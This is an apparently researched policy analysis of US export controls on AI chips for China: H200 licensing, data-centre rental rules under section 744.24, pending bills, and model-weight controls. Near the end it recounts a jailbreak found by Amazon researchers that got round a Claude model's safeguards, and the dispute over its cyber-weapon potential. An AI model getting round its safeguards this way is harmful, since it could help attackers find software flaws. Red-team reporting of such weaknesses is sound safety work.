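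The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May 2026, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Li (2026) reported in July that more buyers were getting licences but deliveries remained negligible (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress the same week that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

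Beijing softened its position slightly that summer. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. The officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, relays these terms.

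The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* notes that in practice this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

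Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At around $30,000 each, that is some 80,000 chips, and such sales in the previous quarter had been less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the sources may have been wrong. The sales figure is the better guide, and it is consistent with reports that several Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

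On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before, amid the controversy over Megaspeed, and BIS had just announced its rule on rented computing. But Chinese limits were already costing Nvidia money. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on the H200 in the first half of its financial year and told investors that it could not sell everything its licences covered.

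As of early December 2026, Nvidia can legally sell the H200 to China with a licence, but it isn't doing so. The 50 per cent cap seems never to have been the obstacle. If Americans had bought a million H200s, the cap would have allowed 500,000 for China, more than twice what Beijing was reportedly prepared to let in.

Chinese companies have meanwhile ordered Nvidia chips that are weak enough to comply with the export rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion at list price. That is more than ten times the value of the licensed Hopper chips Nvidia sold in its best reported quarter under the January rule. The orders may not all be delivered, and Beijing could block these too.

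### The argument over selling

Huang has made the fullest case for selling. In prepared remarks for two House committees on 1 December 2026, he argued that keeping American suppliers out would give Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, a protected home market where it could grow and set technical standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, referring to the mobile networks in which Huawei became a world leader. In May 2025 he valued China's AI market at $50 billion, and Nvidia spends part of what it earns on developing its next chips.

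Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a related argument when the government reversed its position on the H20. He wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. Programs written for Nvidia's chips rely on its CUDA software, and moving them to Huawei's chips takes work. On this view, Chinese engineers who build on Nvidia chips aren't improving Huawei's tools, and Washington can later withdraw the technology they depend on.

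Opponents of the sales think the chips themselves matter more than the habits users form around them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." He argues that access to them could speed up China's AI development. Chinese companies have engineers, electricity and money, but on this view they lack computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not funding.

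Huang and Amodei both have a commercial interest, since Huang's company sells the chips and Amodei's competes with the Chinese laboratories that would use them. Liang had less reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy, and prices in China support his account. One person told Reuters that sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s in late October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. This is a single source, and worldwide shortages may explain part of the rise, but buyers would not pay that much for chips they could easily replace.

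Huawei's main constraint seems to be how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make. If so, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. Huang could reply that a shortage helps Huawei, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy Huawei's chips and fund better ones, but that argument would be stronger if Huawei were short of customers.

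The argument about dependence has proved weaker, because dependence requires Beijing's cooperation. Chinese officials have let in a limited number of H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and steered companies towards Chinese processors for inference. This helps Chinese AI companies where they most need it and keeps most of the market for Huawei. Even if the United States removed every restriction on the H200, the Chinese government would still be protecting Huawei's market.

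Beijing's limits also weaken the case against selling, at least so far, because some tens of thousands of chips spread over several companies cannot have changed the balance between the two countries' AI industries. The chips still matter to the companies that get them. DeepSeek trained the V3 model it released in December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as the H200, so a delivery of 10,000 H200s is about five times the size of that cluster, though leading models now take far more chips to train.

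Opponents of H200 sales have the better argument. The benefits that Huang and Lutnick describe depend on large sales, which Beijing won't allow, while the benefit to Chinese laboratories comes with the first few thousand chips. The licence lets the Chinese government decide how many chips are sold, up to the cap. The case for selling is stronger for weaker chips used mainly for inference, because Huawei's products are real substitutes for them and Nvidia's sales would take business from Huawei.

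### Congress and the licences

Members of both parties have objected to leaving these decisions to the president. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, of boosting profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had let him.

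In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Nvidia opposed it, and negotiators dropped it from the final text that December, around the time of Trump's H200 announcement. BIS then put a milder version in its January rule, which requires certification that Chinese orders won't delay American ones.

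The main proposal since then is the AI Overwatch Act. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would treat chip licences much like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China, and Congress would have 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted. The notice requirement might have a larger effect, since officials would have to defend each sale to lawmakers before it happened.

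Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got his version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The two chambers then had to agree on one text. Former congressman Todd Tiahrt argued for leaving such measures out, saying he wanted a defence bill that protected American technology without harming the AI chip industry (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

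Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, gave it on the day of the hearing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the act would now bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. That would replace a presumption of denial, which the president's officials can set aside, with a ban they can't waive. The ban would not in itself stop sales of the H200, which is a generation older.

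On 8 December the House's text of the defence bill included the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the package within days. Until the package becomes law, BIS can license H200s for China under the January rule and could extend that rule to Blackwell chips without asking Congress.

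## Computing power rented from data centres outside China

A company can train an AI model on chips rented from a data centre by sending over its data and code and downloading the finished model. The chips stay in the data centre throughout. Export controls apply when an item crosses a border, or when its recipient or use changes abroad, so for years they did not cover rentals, even when the customer was a Chinese company that could not have bought the same chips.

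BIS itself adopted this reading in its 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing. As Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS took a similar view of hosted software. Letting foreign users run a program on an American server was not an export as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. This was reasonable in 2009, when BIS had no special controls on AI chips. After October 2022, it meant that a laboratory in Beijing needed a licence to receive a single H100 but not to use thousands of them in Malaysia.

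### How Chinese companies came to rent abroad

Chinese companies were renting restricted chips soon after the first controls. iFlytek, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2019, used cloud services and third parties to access Nvidia's A100, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The listing restricted what suppliers could send to iFlytek, and renting the chips did not involve sending it anything.

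Much of the later business went to South-East Asia. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much electricity, and developers moved across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia, where land and power were cheaper. Until November 2026 a local operator there could generally buy top Nvidia chips without a licence and rent them to anybody.

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding AI training data. Sending that much data over the internet would have been slow and conspicuous. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, where the engineers loaded the data, planning to take the trained model home. The employer had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, but as suppliers began asking more questions,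 it set up a company in Malaysia with local directors.

That November the same newspaper traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to a data centre in Indonesia. The telecommunications company Indosat had bought them for INF Tech, a Shanghai AI start-up, to use. The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia, and that this had increased after the United States blocked the H20 in April. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access to high-end computing "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. That seems right, since these customers could sign an ordinary lease instead of hiding chips as smugglers must.

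### What section 744.24 requires

BIS closed much of this route with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It issued the 132-page rule without prior notice or comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule's main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, controls AI chips according to what a data centre will do with them.

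Section 744.24 requires a licence to export or reexport advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, when the person doing so has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The data centre can be in any foreign country. The section does not describe renting computing power as an export.

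The control uses the headquarters test that BIS has applied to chip shipments since 2023, and it covers the same companies. It applies to ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, because the parent is Chinese, but not to a Singaporean bank, even if the bank uses the computing power at its Shanghai branch. It also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company that rents through a reseller is still covered.

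The control covers the chips in entries 3A090 and 4A090 and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. A data centre with only chips below the 3A090 thresholds is therefore outside the control, however many it has.

"Knowledge" has its usual meaning under the EAR, which includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Morrison Foerster notes that the test applies at the time of each transaction. For example, a chip may pass from Nvidia to a Taiwanese server maker, then to a data-centre operator in Thailand and a cloud company that leases space from the operator. Nvidia needs the licence if it knows when it sells the chip that a Chinese company will rent it, but if only the server maker knows, the server maker needs the licence. BIS expects each of them to investigate its customers, including any direct or indirect ownership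 by people in Macau or a D:5 country.

Section 744.24 also covers a data centre that takes on a Chinese customer later, even if the seller had no such knowledge at the time of the sale. Under the EAR, a change in how an item is used within a foreign country can be an in-country transfer, even if the item doesn't move. Before a data centre starts renting its chips to covered customers above the threshold, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer must get a licence. This applies even if that party took no part in the original purchase, so a company that buys an existing data centre is also bound by the restriction.

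An operator also cannot avoid the new control by using foreign-made servers. Foreign goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts are normally outside the EAR, but Morrison Foerster describes the new control as "see-through" because a covered American chip remains subject to it even when built into a foreign server.

### How many chips the threshold allows

The licence requirement begins when a data centre provides covered customers with more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP. For the H100, the calculation is:

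12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5

So 759 H100s are within the threshold and the 760th exceeds it. Blackwell chips are faster, so fewer of them fit:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold | Full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | 759 | 94 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 333 | 41 |

Both rentals that the Wall Street Journal described would have exceeded the threshold. If the 300 servers in Malaysia had eight H100-class chips each, their aggregate TPP was about 38 million, more than three times the threshold. The 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia had an aggregate TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold.

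The best-known AI companies train on far more than 760 H100s. Meta used up to 16,000 of them for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. xAI opened a cluster of 100,000 that year, more than 130 times the threshold, and leading clusters have grown since.

However, the threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, not how long it can use it. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on its 2,048 H800s, or roughly two months. A company with 759 H100s, which are about as fast, could repeat that work in about five months without anyone needing a licence. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million chip-hours, which would take 759 chips more than four and a half years. The threshold therefore allows companies to do research, adapt existing models and, if they are efficient, train a model like the leading Chinese ones of 2024, but it rules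 out an unlicensed training run anywhere near the scale of today's most advanced models.

To stop companies avoiding the limit by splitting rentals across several sites, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, an operator might rent 500 H100s in Johor and 400 on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam to Chinese customers. Separately, the sites provide 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP, and neither needs a licence under section 744.24. If they are linked, the total is 14.2 million TPP and both need one.

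Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to covered customers from the rest. It also says companies should address the threshold and the method of aggregation in their comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. A harder case is a customer that rents from several unconnected operators and links the sites with its own software, because each operator would see only its own share.

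Splitting work between data centres is less practical for training a model than for running one. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so spreading them across sites slows the work. A company using a finished model to answer users' questions (inference) can put a complete copy in each data centre, and the copies don't need to communicate. The rule therefore probably restricts training more than inference, although BIS says it is concerned about both.

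### The exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products shown to a user. One reason is that BIS considers these systems less dangerous. Another is commercial, as Chinese-owned apps and shops have hundreds of millions of users outside China and need computing power near them. Without the exception, running TikTok's feed in Jakarta might require an American licence.

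The same chips can run recommender systems or train AI models. ByteDance does both, and its AI models are among China's most capable. An operator that rents it 5,000 H100s for recommendations can't easily tell whether it is also using them for training, and cloud companies generally promise not to look at their customers' data. The operator could ask for a written undertaking or watch for patterns of use that suggest training, but neither is very strong evidence, and recommender systems are increasingly built like large language models. This is probably the easiest part of the rule to abuse, and ByteDance, which has the most to gain from it, is also one of the largest Chinese renters.

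### Case-by-case review, and 90 days to get it

The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications under section 744.24 case by case, with no presumption of denial, so the new requirement does not ban renting to Chinese companies. News reports that the United States has "blocked" Chinese companies from foreign data centres overstate the requirement.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", but it is also more lenient towards Chinese companies that rent chips than the shipment rule is towards those that own them. If a Chinese company's German subsidiary wants to install 1,000 H100s in a Frankfurt data centre, the supplier's application faces a presumption of denial, whereas it gets case-by-case review if a German operator installs the same chips in the same building and rents all of them to the subsidiary.

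The difference is defensible because an operator can cut off a tenant in minutes, and officials can make that a condition of the licence, whereas a chip that has been sold is hard to recover. A rented chip also stays in a country where American inspectors may be welcome. But a customer that has already trained and downloaded a model keeps it after being cut off. BIS could also make case-by-case review nearly as strict as a presumption of denial by leaving applications unsigned, so the first decisions will be a better guide to the policy than its wording.

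Data centres that were already providing covered customers with more than the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not merely apply for one. The legal limit for handling an application is also 90 days, and many take far longer, so even an operator that applied on the first day could reach the deadline without a decision. Unless BIS speeds up these cases or extends the deadline, some operators will have to choose between dropping their Chinese customers and risking a violation by serving them without a licence.

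BIS says that operators that continue an existing rental without a licence will "face future export restrictions", but it does not say in that passage that continuing would itself be a violation. This is probably because an existing rental involves no new shipment or change of use, so there may be nothing for a licence to authorise. BIS can still block chip sales to the operator, and a data-centre company that can't buy the next generation of Nvidia hardware has poor business prospects.

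### Licences for five more countries

The second main part of the rule restricts chips by destination, regardless of who will use them. Since 19 November a seller has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

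BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and there is evidence of this for at least some of them. In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that went on to Malaysia and may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips, which suggests that its government saw a problem. Brazil is a less obvious choice because it is far from the known smuggling routes, but it has attracted a different kind of Chinese demand. TikTok announced a very large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará in 2025.

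The licence requirement does not apply when the recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the seller files reports. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, these reports are due monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one.

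This exclusion covers only the five-country requirement. An American cloud company still needs a licence under section 744.24 if it knows it will rent the chips to Chinese companies above the threshold. Oracle has reportedly been one of ByteDance's main suppliers of rented chips in Malaysia, and being American does not exempt that business from section 744.24. The table shows how the two requirements combine when an operator wants to bring in new H100s.

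| Operator and site | Chips for Chinese customers | Five-country licence? | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Johor | None | Yes | No |
| American company in Johor | None | No, but the seller reports | No |
| American company in Johor | 2,000 | No, but the seller reports | Yes |
| German company in Frankfurt | 500 | No | No |
| German company in Frankfurt | 2,000 | No | Yes |
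| American company in Virginia | 2,000 | No | No |

As the last row shows, section 744.24 doesn't apply to a chip that stays in Virginia, because the chip is never exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. A Chinese laboratory that loses its computing power in Johor could in principle rent replacement capacity in the United States. The November rule doesn't stop American cloud companies from providing it, though they may refuse, and the customer is easier to monitor at their American locations.

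The five-country requirement can be defended as a second safeguard, because an operator can lie about its customers and section 744.24 depends on somebody knowing the truth. Making the operator apply before it gets any chips lets officials ask who owns it and who will use them. But the requirement burdens every honest buyer in those countries, including universities and banks with no Chinese customers. Excluding American companies reduces that burden for the largest investors but makes the requirement look like industrial policy, and governments in the region are likely to notice.

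### First reactions

Congress had wanted a rule like this for years. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He praised the rule for closing the loophole but did not mention that officials could still license the same rentals.

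The rule's authorship attracted more comment in Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the National Security Council and the Treasury wrote the rule and directed the work. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS issued the release while Commerce was under attack over its handling of Megaspeed, and it seems to have wanted the public to know who wrote the rule. Companies with questions about the threshold or the exception for recommender systems may now have to rely on the interpretation of officials who did not draft them.

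On 12 November, before the rule appeared but with American restrictions already expected, Malaysia's government said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of high-end chips, according to a Reuters account in the South Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (박지은, 2026). Such a law could help Malaysian operators, since American officials are more likely to approve a sale if a local regulator checks who uses the chips. It would also give Malaysia an answer if Washington accused it of tolerating evasion. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with further licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system, Entity List entries for the foreign companies involved, or import restrictions, which are a serious threat to a small trading country.

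Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, told Bloomberg that the American measures would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centres across the region. He expected Malaysia to suffer most, but Thailand and Indonesia to be affected too. His prediction is plausible because many operators built for Chinese tenants and must repay their loans even if their data centres are half empty.

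The rule gives these operators a strong reason to look for American tenants instead. An American company can bring its own chips to a rented hall in Johor without a licence, so it can fill the space sooner than a local cloud company that has to apply for one. How many come will depend on unmet demand in the region. With computing power scarce worldwide, a good site with electricity should find a tenant eventually, but perhaps not at the rent a Chinese company was paying. An operator that already owns thousands of H100s, however, needs customers for those particular machines, and American AI companies mostly want newer ones.

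### Whether the law reaches a cloud service

Lawyers disagree with BIS about the past as well as the future. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier AI data centres that Chinese-headquartered companies used remotely. If supplying those data centres was lawful, the operators only have to decide what to do by February, but if a shipment needed a licence and didn't have one, the seller may face a civil penalty of up to twice the shipment's value.

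Wiley Rein's account favours the operators. According to the firm, American controls before the rule did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips would have required a licence. It would be unfair to punish companies that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions.

The government could still justify penalties in some cases, but not for an ordinary rental to a Chinese software company in 2024, at least under the opinions BIS had published by then. Those opinions concerned the service of providing computing power, and did not establish that every sale of chips to a service provider was lawful. In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier could need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese-headquartered companies and that those models would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.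 A data centre built for a single Chinese tenant, with chips the tenant chose and paid for in advance, might also look more like a disguised purchase than a rental.

BIS has a stronger legal basis for controlling new chips. It has long required licences for items based on their intended use, for example in missiles or, since 2022, in Chinese supercomputers. Section 744.24 uses the same method by attaching a condition to the sale of a chip. Like Changji Esquel, a company that challenged the section in court would also have to show that officials plainly overstepped the statute.

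This method requires a sale or a change of use to which BIS can attach a condition, so it gives the agency little control over rentals that were already running and none over chips in Virginia. To control those directly, BIS would need authority over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a perceived gap in the agency's powers that helped persuade the House of Representatives to pass the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR. The Institute for Security and Technology says the bill aims to bring some foreign use of computers in the United States under export controls, and that cloud companies would have to do more to verify their customers' identities.

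The bill needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature to become law. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as backers of the Senate version. Meanwhile, an operator contesting section 744.24 can argue from the bill that BIS lacks this power, because Congress would not need to grant a power BIS already had. BIS can answer that legislators often pass laws to settle a doubt, and that a pending bill is poor evidence of what a 2018 statute means. That answer is probably enough to defend the licence requirement for new chips. It would be less convincing if BIS tried to punish an operator for continuing a rental that began before the rule, using chips the operator already owned.

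## Export controls on AI models

BIS has general rules for AI chips but none in force for AI models. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the wider result as a de facto licensing system for American models, run under a framework that the Trump administration had still not published in October.

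### Weights, code and online access

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law fits model weights most cleanly because they are the technology itself. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, so sending them abroad is much like sending any other software.

Sharing source code, the human-readable program behind a model, can count as an export even if the code never leaves the United States. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the EAR treat this as a "deemed export" to China, unless the engineer is a permanent US resident. The same rule applies to controlled technology, which probably includes model weights. American AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a strict control would first affect their own staff.

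Published code and weights fall outside the EAR. Once a developer lets anyone download a model's weights without restriction, BIS cannot require a licence to send a copy to China. One practical reason is that nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights when they publish them.

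A control would therefore have to stop publication in advance, which raises a constitutional problem. In a 2000 case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. Whether it also protects model weights, which no human can read, is less clear. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

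Online access is the hardest case for export controls because the user sends questions to the developer's server and gets answers back without receiving the weights. It resembles hosted software, which BIS had long treated as a service rather than an export. Most foreign customers use the leading American models this way, so a control on weights alone would not affect them.

### The rule on weights that BIS never enforced

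BIS has written one general control on weights. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 it created category 4E091, for models whose training took at least 10^26 operations. A rule of thumb gives the number of operations from the model's parameters (its weights) and the tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. In early 2025 the category could have covered only a few of the newest models.

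The control would not have applied to Llama or V3 anyway, because their developers published the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) limited it to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since controlling them would have achieved little. As open models improved, including Chinese ones, the category would have covered fewer American models.

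The rule divided the world into three groups of countries, which it used for chips as well as weights:

| Destination | Top-grade chips | Weights in 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No licence for companies headquartered in the group, if they gave certain undertakings | No licence for companies headquartered in the group |
| Most other countries | Licences up to a national cap, with exceptions | Presumption of denial, except for secure sites run by companies from the United States or the 18 partners |
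| Macau and Country Group D:5 | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

For most countries in the middle group, the cap was 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. A separate exception for small orders allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS could also approve large data-centre companies to build beyond the cap.

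The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) extended the control to models trained abroad through a new foreign direct product rule, which treated a data centre like a factory. The weights of any 4E091 model were subject to the EAR if the data centre that produced them used advanced chips subject to the EAR. A French company that trained such a model in Paris on H100s would have needed an American licence to send the weights to an Indian company, even if no American had worked on the model. Further training or compressing the weights would not have changed this.

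BIS also warned cloud companies about training 4E091 models for customers headquartered outside the United States and the 18 partners. It said that the customer might take the finished weights abroad without a licence, and that the cloud company would then have aided the violation. This early attempt to deal with rented computing covered only the largest training runs.

The licence requirement for weights would probably have stopped few sales, because companies that keep their weights secret rarely want to share them. The security conditions mattered more, because they would have made weights harder to steal. For example, a company from the favoured group could store controlled weights in India only in a facility that met specified guidelines.

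Companies were due to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed targeted controls on South-East Asia and other smuggling hotspots among the possibilities, and BIS introduced roughly such controls in November 2026. The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally removed it that month, though Rozenshtein dates its repeal to Trump's return to office.

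### What control on weights remains

BIS has not replaced 4E091. An American company's unpublished weights are probably still subject to the EAR, but unless another entry covers them, they count as EAR99 and usually need no licence. A company does need a licence to send weights to a firm whose Entity List entry covers everything subject to the EAR, to an embargoed country such as Cuba, or to anyone it knows will use them for weapons of mass destruction or Chinese military intelligence. BIS can also require a licence by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The H200 licence conditions also restrict some weights trained on chips sold to China.

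An American lab therefore needs a licence to send a single H100 to an unlisted software company in Shanghai, but probably not to send that company the weights of a model that took tens of thousands of those chips to train. Labs keep such weights in the United States more out of commercial self-interest than because of the law.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two models had the same underlying capabilities, including a strong ability to find software flaws. Anthropic offered Mythos to selected organisations and Fable, which had more safeguards, to the public. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way to get round Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government.

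At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to send either model abroad or to release it to a foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US permanent residents did not count as foreign. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

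As legal authority, Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military intelligence, and a provision of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technology. His stated reason was an "unacceptable risk" that the models would go to a military-intelligence user or use, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. He did not explain what that use would be.

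The central dispute was over how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it could help make a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model when officials asked. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak.

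Much of the evidence for Anthropic's account comes from Anthropic, including the tests in which weaker models reproduced Amazon's results. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. If those models could do the same, removing Fable gave little protection against foreign spies and took a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems. Officials could reasonably have asked for a pause of a few days to test a worrying report, but the need for such a test is a poor basis for an open-ended licence requirement covering every foreigner.

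The timing also gave reason to suspect a political motive. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. These events do not show that Lutnick acted for political reasons, but outsiders could not rule it out because the letter was secret and contained no technical findings.

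### Was using the models an export?

The order had a solid legal basis if it barred Anthropic from sending the weights abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on whether the order could also stop foreigners from using the models online, and finds the legal basis for that novel and uncertain.

How far the order applies inside the United States depends on the meaning of "release". A deemed export occurs only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign national. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights or code.

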